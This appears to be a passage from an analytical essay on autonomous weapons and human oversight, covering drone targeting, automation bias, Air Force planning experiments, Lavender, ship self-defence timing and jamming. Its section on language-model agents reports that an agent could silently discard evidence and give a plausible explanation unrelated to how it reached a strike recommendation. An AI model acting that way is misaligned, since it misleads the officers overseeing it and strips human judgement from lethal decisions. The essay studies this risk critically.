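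A weapon that correctly identifies a military vehicle may still attack people who are surrendering or cause disproportionate harm to civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported analysts' concern that weapons like the Molniya leave machines to interpret the laws of war. Investigators described nothing in the Molniya's code that did this. They found a list of things to attack, and reported no attempt to estimate how many people were near the propane tanks or whether destroying the tanks justified the danger to them. If anyone considered these questions before the attack, it was the people who chose the petrol station.

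### Why test scores are a poor guide to combat

The 95 per cent in the example would normally come from a test in which engineers run the program on pictures it was not trained on and count its mistakes. The score predicts how the program will perform if the battlefield looks like the test pictures. Smoke, snow, damaged vehicles and new paint can make the battlefield look different.

Two programs with identical scores on one test may perform very differently when conditions change. In 2021 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI compared two image classifiers that were both right 76.2 per cent of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unexpected places, the first was right 72.3 per cent of the time and the second 32.6 per cent. The first was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the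 internet, and the second on ImageNet's own training pictures.

That comparison is several years old and did not involve weapons, and more recent programs may cope better. It also shows that broader training can make software much more robust. But a buyer who looked only at the ImageNet scores could not have told which program would fail.

An enemy makes the problem worse by looking for mistakes to exploit. In Zaporizhzhia, people have propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image-recognition software, according to Tom's Hardware. In the road example, if the enemy put a disguise that always fooled the program on all 20 military vehicles, the program would miss all of them and flag only 49 civilian vehicles. It would still score 95 per cent in a test without the disguise.

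Engineers can respond by retraining the software. Kronshtadt, another Russian drone maker, offers Mushtra-E, a system that lets a military unit retrain its drones' recognition software on pictures from its own flights. According to CSIS, this is meant to keep detection reliable as battlefield conditions change. Retraining might well defeat a particular disguise, but the old test score no longer applies to the retrained software.

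Some future weapons might keep learning while in use. In Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (2026), the researcher Ayeza Areej argues that commanders would learn less and less from such a weapon's official certificate, because its behaviour could change after the tests. The argument is not based on an experiment, and Areej acknowledges that the drones in Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia were not learning from the battlefield. But a weaker form of the objection already applies to software that engineers retrain every few weeks.

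Armed forces could get better evidence by having an opposing team design disguises for the tests, and by counting the civilian vehicles the weapon attacked as well as the military ones it hit. None of the accounts of Bakhmut or Zaporizhzhia includes such a count.

### Which kind of autonomy machines have reached

Weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, such as the Phalanx, existed long before these drones. But a drone costing far less than a missile can now carry software that looks for targets on the ground, where civilians live. The recovered hardware makes it very likely that Russia has used such drones in combat. It is plausible, but not proven, that Ukrainian ones killed soldiers in 2024.

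There is much less evidence that robots can cope with unforeseen events unsupervised. Some V2Us can navigate without satellite signals, and CSIS reports that when air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. That is impressive, but the designers of an attack drone can foresee that some will be shot down. The Molniya flew into an apartment building beside a petrol station, though its designers could have foreseen such a building too. CSIS describes Russia's achievement as "functional independence at the tactical edge" rather than comprehensive autonomy.

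None of these machines chose its own goals. The quadcopters near Bakhmut hunted soldiers because a unit had sent them to, and the Molniya flew to a petrol station its operators had picked.

Drones that choose their own targets also remain rare. Meduza reports that, until now, armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto targets that an operator has already chosen. The ordinary Molniya works this way, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. King is therefore still right that armies use AI mainly to find targets, and much less to let weapons act alone. That could change quickly, though, because the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia was also a Molniya, with a cheap computer and different software.

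## Whether humans and machines decide better together than apart

People still choose or approve most targets, so good targeting depends heavily on how well they work with the software that finds those targets. Augmentation, including Scharre's centaur, rests on the assumption that a person and a machine together will decide better than either would alone, but a person can also make a machine's decisions worse.

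### When human review reduces errors

Suppose software sorts pictures of vehicles into military and civilian, and an officer reviews each answer and can reverse it. She will correct some of the software's mistakes and wrongly reverse some of its correct answers. Her review reduces errors only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

Let e be the share of the software's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the officer corrects, and o the share of correct answers that she overturns. The error rate after her review is

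e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o,

and the review helps only if

e × c > (1 − e) × o.

If the software is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it makes 100 errors in 1,000 pictures. An officer who corrects half of them leaves 50. If she also overturns a tenth of the 900 correct answers, she adds 90 errors, and the total rises from 100 to 140, or 14 per cent. To end up with fewer errors than the software alone, she would have to overturn fewer than 50 of the correct answers, or one in 18.

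The same officer would improve a worse machine and do more damage to a better one:

| Software's errors in 1,000 pictures | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she overturns | Errors after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 70 | 220 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 108 |

As the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

This sum counts every error as equally bad, which few people would accept in war. Suppose each of the 50 errors she corrects would have been an attack on civilians, and each of the 90 correct answers she overturns lets a military truck escape. Her review is worth having if an attack on civilians is more than 1.8 times as bad as letting a truck escape.

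It also matters which answers the officer sees, because even a mediocre reviewer is very useful when most of the alarms are false. On the road where 1 vehicle in 50 was military, the program flagged 68 vehicles, of which 49 were civilian. An officer who rejected half of the civilian flags and a tenth of the 19 military ones would spare about 24 civilian vehicles and lose about 2 military targets.

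### What experiments have found

The largest body of evidence on whether people meet this condition comes from outside the military. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that measured how well people and an AI system performed separately and together. The papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, describe 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons. The review puts these on one scale using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

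On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64. But they did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

Which partner was stronger made a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly, because the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both tasks:

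| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people could change the machine's answers, they ended up with four fewer correct answers than the machine alone for every 100 hotel reviews, but 17 more for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine.

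The kind of task mattered too. In most of the experiments, people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as someone does when approving or refusing a strike. In these, combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.27. When people had to create something, such as a text or a picture, combinations did better by 0.19, although there were too few of these comparisons to rule out an effect of zero.

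These results do not apply directly to a military headquarters. The people in the experiments included doctors, students and online workers, and the results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The study also left out tasks that a person or a machine cannot do alone. But in more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, as a human in the loop does. The AI in these experiments is also at least three years old. If newer systems beat people at more tasks, adding a person should reduce performance more often.

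Both sides of the debate can therefore cite the study. People who think a human must decide, for legal or moral reasons, will compare the team with a person working alone and conclude that AI helps. Those who would accept a machine's decision will compare the team with whichever does better alone, the person or the machine, and question whether the person is needed.

### How chess teams lost their advantage

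For some years, chess, one of Cummings's examples, supported the case for combining people and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both allowed to consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers helped both players avoid tactical blunders, so Kasparov's greater skill at avoiding them gave him less of an advantage.

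In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament was open to any mix of players and programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing their programs to examine the right positions in depth.

That skill was valuable because the programs had weaknesses that a person could recognise, but programs now have far fewer of them. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, without losing any of their 100 games. A strong player who overrules a leading program today is usually making a mistake, like the officer who reviews software that is wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

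It is hard to say exactly when the teams lost their advantage, because few contests since have matched them against programs playing alone. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly all top-level games end in draws. This suggests people now add very little, though it may also mean that chess is a draw when both sides play well.

Chess is good evidence that a human advantage over machines can be temporary, but weak evidence about how long one will last in war. Chess programs improved so quickly partly because they could play millions of games and find out at once who had won. If targeting software identifies a man as a fighter and an aircraft kills him, the army may never learn whether he was one. A chess player also sees the whole board and has only one aim, unlike a commander in war.

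### The Air Force's tests

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI with its battle planners in Las Vegas, in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. For the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, software developers watched crews match weapons to targets and built tools to help them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them.

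Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the people took about 16 minutes to produce three. But not all of the software's options would have worked. For example, he said, it might propose a weapon with an infrared seeker without accounting for cloud. He thought a person would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

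Henley (2025) gave a more positive official account in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reporting that machines generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Claude's figures of ten against three show a much smaller advantage, so the two accounts presumably used different measures. A Royal Australian Air Force summary with the same title called the machines' recommendations "comparably accurate", which would mean that the software was faster but no more accurate.

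In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems such as finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield had been damaged, or protecting a disabled ship. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the military's own report, people typically took 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48 per cent of those plans were viable and tactically valid. The figure for the best AI tool was 97 per cent, and the AI systems could produce plans in under a minute.

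Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which the human planners tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text so its software could use them. None of the tools was ready for operations, and producing these plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order a force could carry out.

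The comparison also favoured the machines by comparing the best of several tools with the typical human result. A fairer test would have compared the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

The Air Force led the experiments and evaluated the plans itself. According to the U.S. Department of War, the 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, supplied the data on operators' performance in the second experiment. The wing knows a great deal about measuring how people work, but the Air Force also wants these tools to succeed. The 97 per cent figure would be more convincing if outside judges had evaluated the plans without knowing which ones came from software.

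DVIDS gives a score for the best machine and a score for the people, but not the most important one for judging augmentation, a score for plans that people made with a machine's help. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave her a good start. The team might have beaten the 97 per cent if she could turn those into complete plans, but perhaps not if she spent her time changing plans that were already sound.

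Later experiments have not filled this gap. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported faster decisions and better teamwork. In Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force laboratory's DASH lead said that a well-designed team frees some of the operator's attention. The operator might use that attention to check the software's plans, but the law of stretched systems predicts that her commander will give her more plans to approve.

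### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty for people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate, which is often the hardest part. Operators have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, then take over in an emergency, when their skills have faded from lack of use.

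Bainbridge pointed out that if engineers use a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good way of telling whether a particular decision is right. She also concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

This makes the officer's review less useful than it appears in the earlier table, which was based on her catching half the errors however rare they became. If she trusts the best software so much that she catches only a tenth of its errors, she will correct 2 of the 20 mistakes in 1,000 pictures. Her review will then do almost no good, though it may also do little harm, because she will probably overturn fewer correct answers too.

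Researchers call this tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking *automation bias*. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people make more such errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. The opposite mistake is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject advice from a machine that is more reliable than they are. The War Zone mentions a pilot in an earlier DARPA test who switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

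Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both tendencies among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify pictured aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or an enemy's. After five practice pictures, they saw ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden, and had seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong. The advice came with a note that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. Respondents could then keep or change their answer.

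People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answer after an AI advised them. The probability was 20 per cent for those with the least background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while greater knowledge makes them aware of its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could leave soldiers more inclined to defer to a machine than if they had taken no course.

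However, changing an answer can be reasonable, since the advice could be right. Also, the respondents were members of the public, who risked nothing if they mistook an airliner for a bomber.

### Patriot, Vincennes and Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. The system misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and the crew had a chance to catch the error but fired. Britain's Ministry of Defence later reported that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that this crew had about a minute to decide.

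In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as a warning about algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a descending aircraft and took it for an Iranian fighter. The crew may not have distrusted the computer. They misread correct data, perhaps because they expected an attack, and a machine that only displays the right numbers cannot prevent that. Arkin's robot, which has no fear of being hit, would have had an advantage here.

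Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado but would not have saved the airliner. Neither accident shows how often people improve a machine's decisions, because nobody investigates the cases in which a crew correctly left an aircraft alone.

The dispute over Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas, is about whether people reviewed its output at all. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from intelligence officers who had used it. One described the 20-second checks and said that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval", as quoted in an opinion piece republished by Formosa Deportiva. Another defended the system with an argument like Arkin's. He said that "the machine did it coldly" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend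 two days earlier.

The army replied that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to check independently that each target met the conditions in international law and the army's own orders.

Drawing on later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also say that the first reports, in which officers had only seconds to decide on a strike, were probably wrong. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The officers were anonymous and the army has an interest in denying their story, so outsiders cannot determine how long a typical review took.

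Both explanations may be partly true. If commanders decided that a certain level of confidence was good enough, an officer with a long list had little reason to look further. A commander made the judgement once, for thousands of people, much as the planners of Arkin's ethical governor set a threshold before the mission.

If the officers' account is accurate, their review could have removed very few errors. Suppose a tenth of the names were wrong and checking that each target was male caught one error in twenty. The error rate would fall from 10 per cent to 9.5 per cent.

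### When software chooses what the reviewer sees

More time would not help an officer whose evidence is incomplete. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that a new kind of software, called an *agent*, could leave people approving strikes without exercising any real judgement. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The agents are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can plan a series of steps, use other programs and sensors to carry them out, check the results and try again.

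In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander tells an AI agent in ordinary language that a hostage may be on one of several trucks, and asks which one. The agent compares pictures, finds that three cameras have picked up a little blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and reports the most likely truck. It could also send another drone for a closer look. Older software could have done this only if somebody had programmed the search beforehand.

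Davidovic identifies four features that make such agents both attractive and dangerous. The agents take the initiative, deciding which sensors to use and when to ask a person. They interpret messy and conflicting information. They break a commander's goal into smaller goals and rearrange these as the situation changes. They also remember earlier events and adjust to them, so an agent might accept a less certain identification because trees had altered a vehicle's apparent colour the day before. Each feature moves a choice from a person to the software, and the person may not know there was a choice to make.

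Davidovic's central claim is that, for human judgement to be exercised, a person's thinking must at least help explain why a weapon hit one target instead of another. Davidovic argues that if an agent has selected and combined the evidence, its choices explain the strike much better than the officer's approval does.

One could object that the officer still makes the final decision. Davidovic replies with the example of a police officer who tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the missing video explains her mistake.

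Davidovic also considers whether people could exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent, or could monitor it as it works. Design choices seem too remote to explain a particular strike if the agent keeps changing its plans. Monitoring would involve so much information that another AI system would have to do it, and the person would then be judging that system instead of the evidence.

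The comparison with the prosecutor has a weakness, because a human withheld the evidence. Commanders have always relied on staff to decide which reports to pass on, and few people would say that such commanders exercise no judgement. A better reason to worry about agents is that a commander can ask an intelligence officer why she left something out and discipline her for it, while an agent may give a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached the result.

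It is also unclear how much armed forces already use such agents for this work. Davidovic discusses Lattice, a program from the American company Anduril that combines data from thousands of sensors, but says there is no public evidence that a language model runs it. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, calls for agents to support everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's chief AI officer has since promised a network of agents that keeps human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

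If the agent leaves out a week of pictures in which the truck delivered water to a village, an officer reviewing the truck under the trees cannot correct the mistake, however carefully she looks at the rest. She would need to see what the agent discarded, or at least be able to ask for it.

Davidovic thinks a ban on these uses is unrealistic and proposes that governments stop treating human approval as their main protection. Under this proposal, they would test people and agents together, build in limits that no language model can reinterpret, and decide how far removed a person's judgement may be from a strike. Someone who wants people to remain in charge could accept nearly all of this and add that an army should not use an agent where those measures fail.

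### What training and better design can do

There is some evidence that soldiers can learn to resist bad advice. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where careful respondents could check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, a cadet had an 8 per cent chance of following it, against 18 per cent for a member of the public with similar characteristics.

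Training is a plausible explanation, because cadets study both military decisions and AI. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The researchers adjusted for this in their estimate, but could not as easily adjust for the three years between the two surveys, when many people began using chatbots. Kahn and colleagues accept that they have not proved training made the difference.

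The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that the cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520. The cadets' percentages are based on 516 trials, which must be nearly all of the rounds with advice.

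Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. Officers should pay attention to such information, but in this experiment the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random. The adviser described as well tested was therefore no more reliable than the other, and the cadets had no way to tell.

Better screen design may help as well. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's answer and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable. Very simple or hard-to-follow ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average.

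In both aircraft experiments, respondents had to answer before they saw the advice. An officer who receives a target that Lavender has already identified has no answer of her own to compare with it. Armies could require officers to make their own judgment first for at least a sample of targets, which would also show how often reviewers and software disagree. This would take longer than approving what is already on the screen, and the experiments did not test whether answering first reduces automation bias.

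People and machines could also divide a task instead of both making the same decision. Software could search the pictures for vehicles, for example, while an officer decided whether the people around them were civilians. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance like this. The combination did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (an effect size of 0.22), but with so few results the true effect could be zero or negative.

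Software could also check people's work. Targeting experts mentioned in the Bloomberg report hope it will automatically compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. This could reveal a clinic that opened after an analyst last updated the target list. On the Vincennes, software might have warned the crew that the aircraft they reported as descending was climbing, though men who had misread one display could have missed a warning on another.

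## Whether speed and jamming leave room for a human

An officer needs time, and usually a working radio link, to make her own judgement before seeing the software's advice or to ask what an agent discarded. In combat she may have neither, which pushes armed forces towards autonomy even when commanders would prefer to keep a person in charge. Large groups of drones add to the pressure because there may not be enough people to direct them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but accepts that autonomy is valuable when commanders must decide quickly or communications fail.

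### How a ship defends itself automatically

The argument from speed is strongest aboard a warship. The Phalanx combines a radar with a 20-millimetre gun, and can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself. According to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), the US Navy wanted it to respond faster than people can. Aegis, which also controls longer-range missiles, can track more than 100 targets at once. The Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete weapon system, "from detection to kill".

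People decide beforehand how much these systems may do. The military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* describes rules, known as *doctrine*, that the crew enter to select the combat system's automatic reactions. A rule might let the ship fire at anything that approaches from the north, below a certain height and above a certain speed. A Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes a similar choice for another ship defence system, which can either recommend an attack and leave the operators to act, or fire the weapons and release decoys automatically.

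A missile that skims the waves stays hidden below the horizon for most of its flight. A radar h₁ metres above the water can first see a missile flying at h₂ metres from a distance of roughly

4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres.

If a ship's radar is 15 metres up, a missile flying at 5 metres comes over the radar horizon about 25 kilometres away. It then reaches the ship in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, or in about 29 seconds at 850 metres a second.

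The crew can't use all of that time to decide. To destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away with an interceptor that averages 800 metres a second, they have to launch within 20,000/v − 5,000/800 seconds of first seeing it, where v is the missile's speed in metres a second.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first sight to impact | 83 seconds | 29 seconds |
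| Time to decide on an interceptor | 60 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Time to impact from one mile away | 5 seconds | 2 seconds |

A trained officer could approve one launch in a minute, and perhaps in 17 seconds if the system has already identified the missile. If eight fast missiles arrived together, she would have about two seconds for each. At the Phalanx's range, she has no time to approve anything. In the Red Sea, a Phalanx destroyed a Houthi missile that had come within a mile of an American destroyer, according to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense Is an Autonomous Gun*.

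Navies can regain some of this time. A radar aircraft that spots the faster missile 100 kilometres away gives the crew nearly two minutes' warning.

Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, argued in *Trust in the Machine* that policymakers who insist on human judgement overestimate how much time crews have. He began with an invented attack on a destroyer in the South China Sea. The captain, on a peacetime mission, has set the Aegis combat system to wait for an operator's permission before firing. The crew sound the alarm less than five seconds before supersonic missiles hit the ship.

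The story shows the harm the cautious setting could do, but the captain had a good reason to choose it. As Montgomery acknowledges, China could mistake an accidental shot for an attack. Automatic modes do make mistakes. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. A nearby frigate's Phalanx, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt.

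### From missiles to people

By 2015 at least 30 countries had human-supervised automatic defences to protect bases and vehicles from attacks too fast for people to respond to. CNA's *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* counts the defence of ships at sea among the less risky uses of autonomy, because the danger to civilians is relatively low. Almost nothing harmless flies towards a warship just above the waves at 850 metres a second, and a missile has nobody aboard. The whole crew may die if the system waits, while firing by mistake will usually only waste ammunition.

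Attacks on people usually leave more time for human judgement. A fighter on foot moves at about 1.5 metres a second and may look like a farmer. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour needs 25 minutes to cover the distance that the faster missile covers in 29 seconds. The attacker can also often choose when to strike. A drone can circle over the road while an officer studies the picture, and if the truck escapes, her army has missed a chance to attack, whereas a missile that gets through can sink a ship.

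Some targets stay in place only briefly. If a rocket launcher drives away five minutes after firing and a weapon takes two minutes to reach it, an officer has at most three minutes to find it, check the surroundings and decide whether to strike. That is uncomfortably short, but about ten times as long as the 17 seconds aboard the ship.

According to Scripps News' *The Future Of Warfare Is Autonomous, But How Close Are We?*, engineers designed gun turrets on South Korea's border to fire automatically, but the people in charge decided to keep control. This is a small piece of evidence that there can be room for a human decision, at least when someone is crossing a border on foot and there is time to ask an operator.

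The argument applies better to defence against drones, which also have nobody aboard. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones against Ukraine between January and October 2026, or roughly 200 a day, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*. The number of jet-powered drones rose from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and Ukraine began shooting down a smaller share of the attacking drones. But the article attributes the decline to Ukraine's failure to prepare interceptors for faster drones, not to slow human decisions, and removing the operator would not make an interceptor fast enough to catch its target.

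### Why jamming defeats a remote pilot

A remote pilot usually sends commands to the drone and receives video from it by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies. Russian units use portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones to disrupt much wider areas, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, often just as the drone descends towards its target.

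With terminal guidance, the pilot doesn't need the link for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a truck on the screen, confirms that it is the target and flips a switch. One program then follows the truck in the picture while another steers the drone. Pilots can often flip the switch when the drone is about a kilometre from the target, before it comes within range of a portable jammer.

A drone flying at 25 metres a second crosses the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. In that time a truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 120 metres, so the drone has to follow the truck rather than fly to where the pilot last saw it.

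Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, interviewed Ukrainian operators, officials and manufacturers, and reported in March 2025 that terminal guidance raised drones' success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. Several military organisations and companies agreed with the figures and told her that one or two drones could now achieve what had taken eight or nine, which is roughly what those success rates imply.

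But the figures come from interviews rather than a count of flights, and some interviewees sell these systems. CSIS says guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, although its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so it would make them only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Success also means hitting somewhere on or near a tank, not necessarily a weak point. The benefit is probably real, but nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison since.

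Ukraine's purchasing plans suggest that its commanders believed in AI guidance. Only about 0.5 per cent of the country's drones had it in 2024, but Bondar estimated that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

### Following a target and choosing one

The pilot chooses the truck before switching on terminal guidance, so the success of terminal guidance is evidence for augmentation, not for letting software choose targets. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war had demonstrated the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. That is a good argument for software that follows a truck the pilot has chosen, but a much weaker one for software that finds its own targets.

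Jamming creates a stronger case for letting a drone select its own target when it blocks the operator's view before anyone has found one. A planner can choose a refinery from satellite pictures, and a drone can reach it without a radio link by comparing the ground below with stored images. A convoy moving far behind the front is harder to target this way. Without a link, the army has to use another weapon, let the convoy go or let the drone choose what to hit.

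UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who suggests an operator could guide a drone to the target's area and then let it search by itself. The expert also warns that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Jamming therefore makes human control harder when a drone's mistake would also be hard to correct.

It can also be hard to tell following a target from choosing one. Suppose the selected truck disappears under some trees and two similar trucks come out. The software has to work out which one the pilot selected. If it picks the wrong one, it has in effect chosen a new target, even though a person approved the attack. Designers could make the drone break off when the match is uncertain, but it would then give up some targets it could have hit.

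Armies can also protect the link between a drone and its operator. One method is *frequency hopping*, in which both keep switching frequencies together so that a jammer has to cover many at once. An older drone from the American company Skydio used fixed frequencies and performed badly in Ukraine. The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, used frequency hopping and more powerful links. In 2024 it withstood seven jammers on a test range, then flew 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of an air-defence battery for a rocket strike. CSIS learned of these results from Shield AI, which had an interest in making them look good.

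Other drones in Ukraine unreel a fibre-optic cable as they fly. Radio jamming cannot affect the cable, but the cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range. Operators of Ukraine's Lyutyi drones still mostly steer the final approach by hand, even to targets more than 1,250 kilometres away, according to CSIS. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the operators stay in contact with the drones. The Lyutyi is good evidence that distance and jamming do not always prevent a person from steering a drone, though other armies may not be able to copy the method.

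### How many drones one person can supervise

One pilot cannot fly 100 drones with a joystick, and military uncrewed aircraft have typically needed at least one operator each. But *GURU* (2026) notes that in a DARPA programme, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. In November 2021, at a US Army training site, a commander in a virtual-reality headset directed a group of flying and ground robots. The commander could order the group to watch a building, for instance, and software would choose suitable robots and plan their routes. Adams compared the job to a quarterback selecting a play, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots,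 Study Finds*.

Sensors worn by the commanders fed a program that estimated their workload about every five seconds. The program classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Overload rose to 16 per cent of the estimates while important visitors watched one session, and the longest spell, of more than four minutes, came on a day when the communications network kept failing.

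The exercise shows that one trained person can coordinate a large group of robots, but we can learn little from it about approving attacks. Both commanders had helped to develop the system. Printed tags marked buildings, hostile fighters and civilians, and the robots identified each tag from a list, so nobody had to decide whether someone was a fighter.

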